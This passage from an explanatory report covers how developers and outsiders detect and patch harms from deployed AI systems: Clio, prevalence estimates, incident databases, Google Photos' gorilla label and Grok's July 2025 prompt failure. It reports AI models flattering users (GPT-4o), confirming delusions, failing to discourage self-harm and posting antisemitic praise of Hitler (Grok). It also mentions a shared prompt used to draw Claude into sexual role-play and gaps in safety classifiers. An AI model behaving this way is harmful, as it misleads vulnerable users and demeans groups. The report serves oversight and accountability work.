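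Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio on 100,000 conversations at $48.81. A person reading one conversation a minute would need almost 1,700 hours. To check Clio's accuracy, they had it sort 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It categorized 94% correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which are probably messier.

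Clio found abuse that no single conversation would have revealed, such as many accounts using the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. A developer could look for stereotypes in a similar way, by grouping stories according to their characters' religion and occupation.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly matched (a correlation of 0.71), but the exceptions exposed errors in the classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestrained role-play on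 sensitive themes. This check treats the model's ratings as the truth, so it can't reveal errors that the model and the classifiers share.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious, because it only identifies patterns across many conversations. It also can't prove that a pattern is absent. They treat its clusters as leads for people to investigate, and Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically on the basis of Clio alone.

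### Published estimates of prevalence

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who showed signs of a crisis or unhealthy attachment. The last column of the table shows these percentages as numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users, a figure Sharma and colleagues cite for the same year.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
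|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding their numbers doesn't give a total. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change significantly as its definitions and methods improve, and that small differences in measurement matter a lot at such low rates.

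These percentages measure the condition of users, not how often ChatGPT harmed them. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and some may have received good answers. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the rate of undesirable responses in these areas by 65–80% in actual use. It did not publish the rates before and after, so outsiders can't work out how many bad answers remained.

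Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring a system's effects on people. They used Clio to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on four levels from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion about a government plot. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases.

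Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because many people who are misled never tell the chatbot.

A small error rate could account for much of the 0.076% figure, as with any rare event. If the classifier wrongly gave the top rating to one conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the figure. In the researchers' check, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This suggests that gross errors are uncommon, but the check counts a "moderate" rating and a "severe" one as agreement. The researchers say that their method does not give high-precision estimates.

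They also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among the conversations that users had rated. The rise was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. But users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started giving ratings, and the data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

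OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. One sign was language that dismisses a user's political views, which comes close to an insult. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, used them to develop a model that grades answers for bias, and ran it on a sample of real traffic. The low rate partly reflects how seldom people ask slanted political questions. If one response in 1,000 dealt with such a question, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean a tenth of those responses were biased.

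*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives something close to an estimate of how often ChatGPT's answers stereotype users. Because ChatGPT can remember a user's name, the OpenAI researchers generated new answers to the opening messages of real conversations under different user names, such as Mary and John. A language model then judged whether the difference between the two answers reinforced a harmful stereotype. Because answers also vary at random, the researchers subtracted the cases in which the difference went against the stereotype.

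Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers to randomly chosen English prompts. The rate was highest, above 2%, when users asked the older GPT-3.5 Turbo for a story. The automated judge matched human raters well on gender but less well on race.

Eloundou and colleagues measured only how fairly a model treats users with different names. If the model writes the same story about a Jewish banker for Mary and John, the method detects no problem. The method also doesn't count slurs, or insults to people outside the conversation. The researchers say developers could use it for continuous monitoring, but the paper gives a single set of measurements from 2024. Neither the paper nor the newer estimates from OpenAI and Anthropic show how often a chatbot demeans someone.

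### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026, NIST published a report by Rao and colleagues, AI 800-4, that shows how unsettled the field is. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They give the total workshop attendance as over 250, although the figures for the separate workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the statements from the workshops and papers by theme. The report describes what practitioners and researchers find difficult, but it doesn't test any monitoring method.

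The report divides monitoring into six categories. It did not design them around insults or stereotypes, but such harms can arise under all six.

| Category | Question it asks | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | An update makes a photo tagger mislabel more faces |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | A filter for slurs stops running on some servers |
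| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | A chatbot flatters its users |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | A man makes sexual images of a colleague |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | A product built on the model breaks the developer's terms of use |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Millions of stories repeat the same stereotype |

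If a different team handles each of these categories, the sexual images go to the security team and the stereotypes to the team that studies society, and nobody may notice that both mostly affect women.

Some obstacles affect every category. Practitioners complained that they lacked trusted standards, and that companies shared too little information and had few incentives to report incidents. They also said that monitoring was expensive and qualified staff were hard to find. New features arrived faster than people could set up monitoring for them.

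Large-scale social effects are harder still to monitor, partly because there is no agreed measure of them. Workshop participants asked how to define impact and how to tell whether some groups suffer more than others. Recording incidents helps little when a harm is spread over thousands of people and is too small for any of them to notice. Developers also can't see how people use models that anyone can download.

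Chat logs also don't show what happens to people after a conversation ends, so researchers have to ask them or run experiments. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab compared patterns of ChatGPT use with users' survey answers, and the Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people that measured loneliness and emotional dependence. A randomised trial can establish causes, which logs can't, but it is too slow for a developer to catch problems with an update released days earlier.

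### Privacy against visibility

Developers that monitor more closely learn more about their users, who tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. Clio protects users' privacy in four ways. The model leaves private details out of its summaries, and again out of the cluster descriptions. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model then removes any cluster description that still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final clusters. The audit tested ordinary use, however, and someone who deliberately tries to extract private information may find some. *Clio* offers no formal guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract private information from such summaries.

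The same protections hide some relevant harms. If clusters needed at least 50 conversations, an example from *CLIOPATRA*, a demeaning pattern that affected 30 people from a small community would not show up. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio may miss clusters about particular public figures. So if hundreds of users asked for degrading jokes about one female politician, the filters might remove the evidence because it included her name.

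Anthropic deals with this by running Clio differently for safety work. It drops the minimum cluster size and the final audit, lets staff trace results back to accounts, and restricts access to a small number of people. This division is reasonable because most staff only need totals, while someone investigating abuse needs to know whose picture it was. But users have to trust the company's internal rules, which could change.

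Privacy limits also make slow harms harder to study. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they couldn't follow one person over several months to see whether she was becoming dependent on Claude.

Outsiders see less than any of these researchers do. Eloundou and colleagues say that nobody else can directly reproduce their results because the conversations are private. Sharma and colleagues published their definitions and classifier instructions, so another company could make the same measurements on its own logs.

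## What outsiders find: users, journalists, researchers and incident databases

People outside a company can't search its logs, but they often find problems that its staff have missed. The programmer Jacky Alciné, for example, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of his friends "gorillas". *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collected 15 such cases, in which people discovered a system's bad behaviour while using it.

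### From a screenshot to a decision

Shen and colleagues divide the process into four stages. First, somebody notices a bad output, usually by accident. They then tell other people about it, often with a screenshot. Next, others try to reproduce the problem and explain it. Finally, the company may change the system if enough people or journalists take an interest.

A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian word for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users tried their own sentences and found the same fault with other countries. During the complaints about Twitter's image cropping, users swapped the ties of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell in test images to check whether the software was selecting for red.

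A screenshot rarely gives the developer enough to act on. It shows one output, often without the earlier conversation or the version of the model, and someone may have edited the image. Staff can look for the conversation in their logs or repeat the request many times, since a chatbot's answers vary. Before choosing a remedy, they have to find out how common the problem is and whether it comes from the model, a filter or the system prompt. A narrow remedy may not last. Google announced in 2020 that it had stopped Translate from choosing "he" or "she" according to stereotypes about jobs, but the bias reappeared in other languages in 2021.

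### Why users notice what testers miss

Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system. After release, the team learned that the system called mosques and synagogues "churches". Any tester could have recognised this mistake, but apparently nobody had thought to look for it.

Testers look for the harms they know about, and a small team shares only some of its users' backgrounds. Hiring crowdworkers doesn't solve this, because they carry out set tasks and may not resemble the product's users. Some harms also depend on the situation. For example, a tester might see nothing wrong with a cheerful translation that would hurt a grieving family.

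But a single user can't easily establish a pattern across many outputs. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, searched for her own name on Google and saw an advert linking it to an arrest record. To find out whether the adverts discriminated, she had to search for many names and compare the results for Black-sounding ones with the rest. Most users lack the time or statistical training for this, so finding such patterns usually takes a researcher or some way of combining many people's reports.

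### Forms, flaw disclosure and bounties

Some developers accept reports of problems, through channels ranging from structured forms to email inboxes. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, even experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send a report. Developers don't normally share the reports they receive, so someone who discovers a request that makes several companies' image generators undress people has to contact each company separately.

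Software security has long dealt with this problem through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw and the companies affected agree how to fix and publicise it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends the same for AI, with centres that pass on reports. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to every report tagged with one of its Llama models. The paper also recommends a safe harbour to protect people who test systems in good faith. Someone who checks whether a generator will undress a real person, for example, could be breaking its terms of use.

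Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed a system for disclosing flaws in AI, with a standard worksheet for reports. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, call it an important starting point but note that it includes little about reports from non-experts.

A bias bounty pays outsiders who demonstrate a flaw. It can attract people with the skills to make comparisons like Sweeney's, but the company decides which flaws deserve payment. Dai, Raji and colleagues add that bounties, like most disclosure schemes, usually aim to fix one bug at a time and so don't reveal patterns across many reports.

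They compare two American systems outside AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which has to respond. As far as they know, the complaints as a whole have never led to enforcement or new laws, although academics have found worrying trends in them. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, by contrast, exists to find patterns. One report of a side effect proves little, but officials investigate if a vaccine has an unusually high number of reports.

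Dai, Raji and colleagues want something similar for AI systems. Anyone affected, including users' relatives, could report a bad experience, and a pattern in the reports would trigger a response such as a rollback. In June 2025 they knew of no such scheme in mainstream use. A company that ran one could act on the results quickly, but it could also ignore or hide them. An outside group could publish them, but it would know less about the system and might run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that outsiders built to check Uber's payments to its workers, no longer exists.

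### Incident databases

The best-known public records of AI harms rely mainly on the press. Volunteers submit material, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news automatically and uses language models to sort it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the database and 9,218 in the monitor, which also lists 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

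These totals are not comparable. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a case that stays in the news for months may appear several times. The AI Incident Database sometimes puts hundreds of instances of a harm into one entry.

An incident has to pass six filters before it enters a database. Someone must detect the harm, connect it with AI and record it. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the incidents reaching each filter passed it, fewer than 2% would pass all six. Databases are likely to include a chatbot that shocks English-speaking users, but almost certain to miss a slight tendency to give one religion's followers worse jobs in stories.

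Entries also contain little information about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions a chatbot whose offensive remarks about minorities were attributed in one classification simply to "distributional bias". The developer might be able to trace the remarks to particular training data or a missing filter, but outsiders can't analyse its internal records.

### What 480 incidents show

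In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used the AI Incident Database to study how companies monitor and correct systems after release. Of 1,365 records, they kept the 1,123 relevant ones from 2020 to 2026. They then excluded cases of deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and impersonation, among others, which left 480. These exclusions probably removed many incidents involving sexual images made without consent.

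Software then searched each incident's reports for keywords and other evidence that the company had met nine provisions. The provisions came from the EU's AI Act and data protection law (the GDPR), and from NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

Companies' internal monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5.0%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases brought the other 456 to light. In 57.5% of incidents, the company or someone else recalled, suspended or removed a system, mostly in reaction to harm. In 77.1% of incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. It also found no evidence of formal reporting in 82.9% of the incidents to which the Act's reporting rule applied. It found evidence of a data-protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data, in only 0.4% of incidents.

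The 5.0% figure covers only problems that became public, so it doesn't measure what share of all problems developers find themselves. If companies had quietly found and fixed 10,000 others, none would have entered the database and the figure would be the same. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Their result does suggest that a company's own monitoring rarely uncovers the problems that become public.

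The 57.5% figure is also uncertain. A keyword search can't reliably distinguish a company that suspended its chatbot from a police force that suspended an officer for trusting facial recognition. Withdrawals attract news coverage, so they are probably more common in the database than among all incidents. The figure doesn't show how long a system stayed off, or whether the company removed all of it or only one feature.

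The paper rates 87.5% of internally detected incidents as fully or partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the others, and suggests that internal monitoring may improve compliance. This comparison is partly circular because how an incident came to light was one factor in the software's compliance rating. If a company's own monitoring found the problem, that counted as evidence that the company was monitoring.

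The legal findings are even weaker. The AI Act became law only in 2024, and its monitoring duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply when the paper appeared in May 2026. Companies seldom publish impact assessments, so news reports would rarely mention them. The paper's table of coding rules also has no entry for these assessments.

Its labels for the NIST provisions don't match the framework either. The paper treats MANAGE 3 as covering communication and MANAGE 4 as covering the withdrawal of systems. In the framework, MANAGE 3 deals with risks from third parties, and MANAGE 4 deals mainly with monitoring, response and communication. The percentages therefore describe what the software found in news reports and shouldn't be quoted as rates of compliance with NIST's provisions.

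### Deciding whether one group is worse off

Suppose 30% of the complaints about a chatbot come from Muslims, who make up 10% of its users. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for imbalances like this. The tester lists the groups to check, which may overlap, and gives each group's share of all users. The tester also sets β, the degree of over-representation to tolerate, and α, the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. Each report only has to state which groups the person belongs to.

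The version that performed best overall works like a series of bets. For each group, the tester starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that the group's share of reports is more than β times its share of users. If Muslims are 10% of users and β is 1.5, the threshold is 15%. If the stake is fixed for simplicity, each report from a Muslim user multiplies the tester's money by 1.85, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85.

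If Muslims send 15% of reports, she breaks even on average, because 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1. Her chance of ever reaching 400 dollars is then at most 1 in 400. If she tracks 20 groups and raises an alarm whenever one reaches 400 dollars, the chance of any false alarm is at most 20 in 400, or 5%. This guarantee holds however long she runs the test and however often she checks the results. If Muslims send 30% of reports, she would typically reach 400 dollars after about 85 reports. The full method adjusts the stake after each report.

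An alarm shows that a group is over-represented among the reports, which could mean that its members suffer more harm or that they complain more readily:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number. If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and its relative reporting is at most 1.25, its relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. The tester can't tell from the reports alone how readily people complain, so they have to assume a limit or estimate one from other evidence.

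Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, set β at 2 and accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm. The betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which had been made by 23 March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk.

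They also simulated complaints from people who were refused mortgages by three large American lenders in 2019. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. With β at 1.2, and people with healthier finances more likely to complain, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports, and the first group it identified had a true risk about 1.7 times the average. Raising β to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed to more than 16,000.

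In the simulations, a faster but less rigorous version of the test sometimes gave misleading results when people with poor finances complained most. At one setting, the first groups it identified had an average risk only 5% above normal.

The researchers did not test the method on insults or stereotypes, which would be harder. Developers often don't know how many of their users are Muslim, and when the people harmed aren't users, the tester has no obvious population to compare them with.

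### Counts and rates

Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show whether AI systems were becoming more harmful, because growing use also adds incidents. Mengesha and colleagues therefore divide harm by exposure, the number of opportunities for it to occur. They applied this to conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or behaviour, or failed to discourage them.

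| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

The database entries suggest that the problem had grown sixfold. The researchers estimate that the number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, while the risk in any one conversation fell by almost half. The lower risk is a reason to think that newer safeguards helped, but there were still 1.6 million more harmful conversations than the year before.

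The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT also applied to other companies' chatbots. The share of bad responses came from tests on especially difficult conversations, so the true totals may be much lower. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers found only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while the rate of harm fell.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow a different idea from epidemiology. They sort types of incident into six phases, as health agencies do with outbreaks:

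1. No evidence that the harm has occurred
2. Rare
3. Rapidly expanding, without effective controls
4. Endemic (persistently common) and unmitigated
5. Endemic but mitigated
6. Rare because controls work

They tested the approach on self-driving cars because California makes companies report every collision and the number of miles driven. Monthly counts in the AI Incident Database correlated only weakly with official collision counts (0.12). The two sources placed a month in the same phase 15% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the number per mile appeared to fall, though chance could easily explain that decline.

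Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one source of evidence. Their classification of deepfakes, their second example, depended on such judgment. Nobody counts how often people make deepfakes, so they estimated exposure from the popularity of free software for making them. Their six-phase rules classified the problem as endemic but mitigated. The researchers chose "unmitigated" instead because they knew of no outside intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level.

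For demeaning answers, the equivalent of miles driven would be the number of conversations or images in which the harm could have arisen. Developers can count these, but outsiders have to estimate them unless developers publish the totals.

### Whose complaints get heard

Incident databases draw on press coverage and share its biases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that every account came from someone other than the child, such as a journalist or a regulator. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce an event that anyone can report.

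News coverage also depends on where harm happens. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites a finding that a disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in American media. Nobody has measured such a ratio for AI harms, but an insult in Amharic is probably less likely to reach a product team in California than the same insult in English.

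The number of reported incidents also changes with public interest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that people report more incidents when AI is in the news, but that individual cases may attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. According to the paper, under-reporting is probably the much larger effect.

Some complaints spread more easily than others. In January 2019, a Twitter user pointed out that a preview had cut off two women's heads but neither man's. Few people joined in, whereas thousands took part in the discussion of race the following year. Shen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including the attention that Black Lives Matter had brought to racism in 2020, but do not reach a conclusion.

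They also compare two complaints about ratings. Business owners suspected that the review site Yelp was hiding good reviews of companies that didn't buy advertising. They organised on Yelp's own forums, attracted wide publicity and filed nearly 700 lawsuits, but never proved the bias. On Booking.com, guests discovered that a hotel given the worst possible marks still received 2.5 out of 10, but they had no place on the site to talk to one another, and the press took little notice. The company eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

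In April 2025, likes and reposts on Twitter helped OpenAI see that GPT-4o's flattery was a widespread problem. The examples were funny or alarming, and anyone could produce one. Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast this with Reddit posts from around the same time about people who seemed to have developed spiritual delusions through ChatGPT. These were long, individual stories about a problem that a rollback could not easily solve, and OpenAI had made no comparable public response by June. In October, it published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania.

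Organised groups can also skew the reports. Dai, Raji and colleagues mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile reviews. If activists urged one group to report a chatbot, the betting test could raise an alarm even though the group had suffered no extra harm. A developer can look for signs of this, such as identical wording, but these also appear when an advocacy group helps people with a real grievance write their reports.

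This supports the objection that public outrage is a poor measure of severity. A company that responded only to the loudest complaints would first fix the failures that produce embarrassing screenshots, and might never reach the harms that affect children or people who don't speak English. It would also give critics a reason to exaggerate.

Public outrage can help a developer find a problem even if it doesn't show how serious the problem is. The developer can then check the complaint, measure how often the harm occurs and ask the people affected how serious it is, as it would after an alarm from its own monitoring. The developer's own measurements have gaps too, and a complaint may be the only sign that its tests measure the wrong thing.

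This reply justifies investigating complaints that attract wide attention, but it doesn't help people whose complaints never do. To reach them, a developer would have to look for harm where few reports come from, for instance by sampling conversations in less common languages or paying local organisations to collect complaints.

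## Patching a running system: blocked words, filters and new instructions

Once developers have confirmed a complaint, they usually want to stop the harm before they have found the cause. The table lists five ways to do this, fastest first. The first four are patches, which leave the model itself unchanged, and the fifth is retraining.

| Change | What the developer alters | Rough time | What stays the same |
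|---|---|---|---|
| Block a word | The labels or search terms the system may use | Minutes to hours | The model, and all its other labels |
| Edit the system prompt | The standing instructions | Hours | The habits the model learned in training |
| Add a filter | A check on requests or answers | Hours for an existing filter, weeks for a new one | The model, which still writes the bad answers |
| Correct the sources | The pages or posts that the system looks up | Hours to days | Copies of the same material elsewhere |
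| Retrain | The model's parameters | Weeks to months | Copies of the old model that others have downloaded |

These times are rough estimates, and they leave out the search for the cause.

### Google Photos and the gorilla label

Google launched Photos in May 2015. About a month later Jacky Alciné, who is Black, found that it had labelled pictures of him and a Black friend "gorillas" and posted the result on Twitter. Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied, "We're very much on it," according to New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018). The company said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". According to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), an executive announced that Photos would stop using the label. He also promised longer-term work on words "to be careful about in photos of people" and on recognising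 dark-skinned faces.

Two former employees later told The New York Times that the error happened because Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people and had asked too few employees to try the feature before launch (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas*, 2023).

Blocking a label is quick because it doesn't require changing the model. An image tagger typically gives every label a score and shows the highest-scoring labels. Suppose it scores a photo of a Black man at 0.6 for "gorilla", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.4 for "person". If the developer blocks "gorilla", the scores don't change, and "animal" becomes the top label.

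Kayser-Bril reported insults of this kind in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. Apple's iPhone software had put pictures of Black people under "Animal". It had also given that label to a white colleague's children, so skin colour wasn't the only thing that could cause this error. Google Vision, a separate labelling service, labelled an image of dark-skinned characters "Mammals", but not a version with lighter skin.

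In 2018 WIRED tested Google Photos on 40,000 images that included many animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It could still find baboons, gibbons and marmosets, and it found capuchin monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey". Searches for "black man" and "black woman" brought up black-and-white photographs. Google confirmed that it was still blocking several words for primates.

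The New York Times ran a smaller test in 2023, with 44 images and four companies' products.

| Product | Animals in general | Gorillas, other apes and monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Found most of them | No results |
| Apple Photos | Found most of them | No results, except where the word "gorilla" appeared in the picture |
| Amazon Photos | Results for every search, but too many | A search for gorillas returned many kinds of primate |
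| Microsoft OneDrive | No results | No results |

Google's and Apple's apps could both find lemurs, which are more distant relatives of humans. Google Photos had found baboons in 2018 but no longer could, so the block may have widened. With so few pictures, though, the app may have just missed them.

It is unclear whether the block is still in place in 2026. The Museum of Failure's undated web page, *Google PHOTOS*, says it was still there "nearly a decade later", but describes no new test. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints that the app's newer search struggles to find photos of a monkey at the zoo. Either the old block or poor search could explain this.

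### Was Google right to keep the block?

Google told The New York Times that the benefit of labelling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident and has since left Google, supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". She argued that few people need to search for gorillas and that a single mistake could have enormous social consequences.

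The scale of the service supports her argument. By 2020, people were uploading 28 billion photos and videos to it every week. Even a much better model that made this mistake once in a billion uploads would make it 28 times a week. Google could hardly have shown beforehand that the rate was even that low, because it would have needed to test about three billion pictures without such an error.

Google's total block was also safer than banning the word only in photos of people, because it worked even when the model was wrong. The narrower ban would have required the software to recognise that a photo showed a person, which it had failed to do with Alciné.

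Critics say Google hid the fault. New York Magazine called the block a "Band-Aid". Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, asked how people could trust the software in other situations if Google hadn't solved this one. The block covered a few words in one product, and similar faults appeared elsewhere. In internal tests, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, according to a person familiar with the matter, and Google hurried to correct the problem before release.

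Mitchell's argument justifies keeping the word off people's screens, but not leaving the model unchanged. Google says it did improve its technology, partly with more diverse images. In 2023 its search tool Lens wouldn't name a gorilla but did find other pictures of gorillas, which suggests that the software could recognise them. But with the label blocked, users couldn't judge the improvement. Google could have kept the block and still published how often the unblocked model confused people with animals in a large set of test photographs. Losing a search term was a reasonable sacrifice, but the lack of such evidence is a fair complaint.

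### Grok's instructions

Changing a system prompt is nearly as fast as blocking a word, and it can affect every answer. OpenAI made an emergency prompt change to GPT-4o before rolling the model back. But instructions can overcorrect, as Google's did with Gemini's pictures of people in 2024, and they can be the original cause of the harm.

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that replies publicly when people tag it in posts on X (formerly Twitter). On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind "anti-white" activism. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes these posts and two earlier failures that xAI attributed to changes in Grok's prompt. In February, an employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May,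 after what xAI called an "unauthorized modification", Grok brought up "white genocide" in replies about baseball.

xAI published its explanation of the July posts a few days later, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code that fed into Grok added a set of discarded instructions. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning. At about 3:13 p.m. they turned Grok off on X, so the update had been live for 16 hours.

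To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the bad replies stopped. It blamed three lines. The first told Grok not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, Grok matched the hatred in the threads it joined. A reviewer might have questioned the first line, but the other two look like ordinary style advice.

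xAI deleted the added instructions. It then simulated the posts and threads that had set Grok off, to confirm that the problem had gone.

NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok seemed to stop posting text by Tuesday afternoon, July 8, which fits the time xAI gave for the end of the episode. This account relies on xAI's own statements for the starting time and the cause.

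Another possible cause of the posts was a line xAI had added to Grok's published prompt over the July 4 weekend, instructing it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI removed the line from Grok 3 after the posts, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). But Grok 4's system prompt, which *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces, has the same line, with the condition that such claims be well substantiated. Either xAI had ruled out the line as the cause or it thought the permission was worth the risk.

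Musk also blamed the model, writing in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025) that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". xAI's statement called the cause independent of the model. Both can be true, because the instructions and the model would explain different things. The added instructions would explain why the posts began that night. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* observes that a slow drift in training data would not explain a change after one update. What the model had learned would explain why a request to be blunt and match the tone led to praise for Hitler. Deleting the instructions removed the trigger but did not change what the model had learned.

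After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. In July the instructions came from other code, so anyone who checked only the published prompt would have missed them. A review has to cover the full text that reaches the model.

### Filters on requests and answers

On the evening of July 8, xAI also announced that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). This describes an output filter, which checks an answer before anyone sees it. An input filter checks the request before the model receives it. Blocking a request at that stage saves the computation needed to write an answer, but an input filter can't help when an innocent request gets an insulting reply, as with Alciné's photographs, which contained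 nothing that would have triggered one.

A list of banned words would have missed one of Grok's phrases, "every damn time", a reference to an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. The phrase contains no slur, and people also use it for ordinary complaints, such as about late trains. A classifier that reads the whole thread has a better chance of catching it, but will also make mistakes. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 1,000 harmless conversations along with 90 harmful ones. If it blocked them instead of sending them to reviewers, it would cut off about eleven harmless conversations for every harmful one. Many of the people cut off would probably be talking about hatred because they suffer from it, such as a Jewish user who asks what a slogan painted on his door means.

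Another kind of output filter sets a minimum score for a label. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch, where Kayser-Bril works, showed that Google's software labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun". When the testers lightened the skin, the label became "tool". Google apologised and now shows "gun" only when its score is very high. Raising the threshold removes low-scoring labels, including some correct ones, but mistakes with high scores still get through. It also doesn't correct the model's tendency to apply the label "gun" more readily when the hand is dark-skinned.

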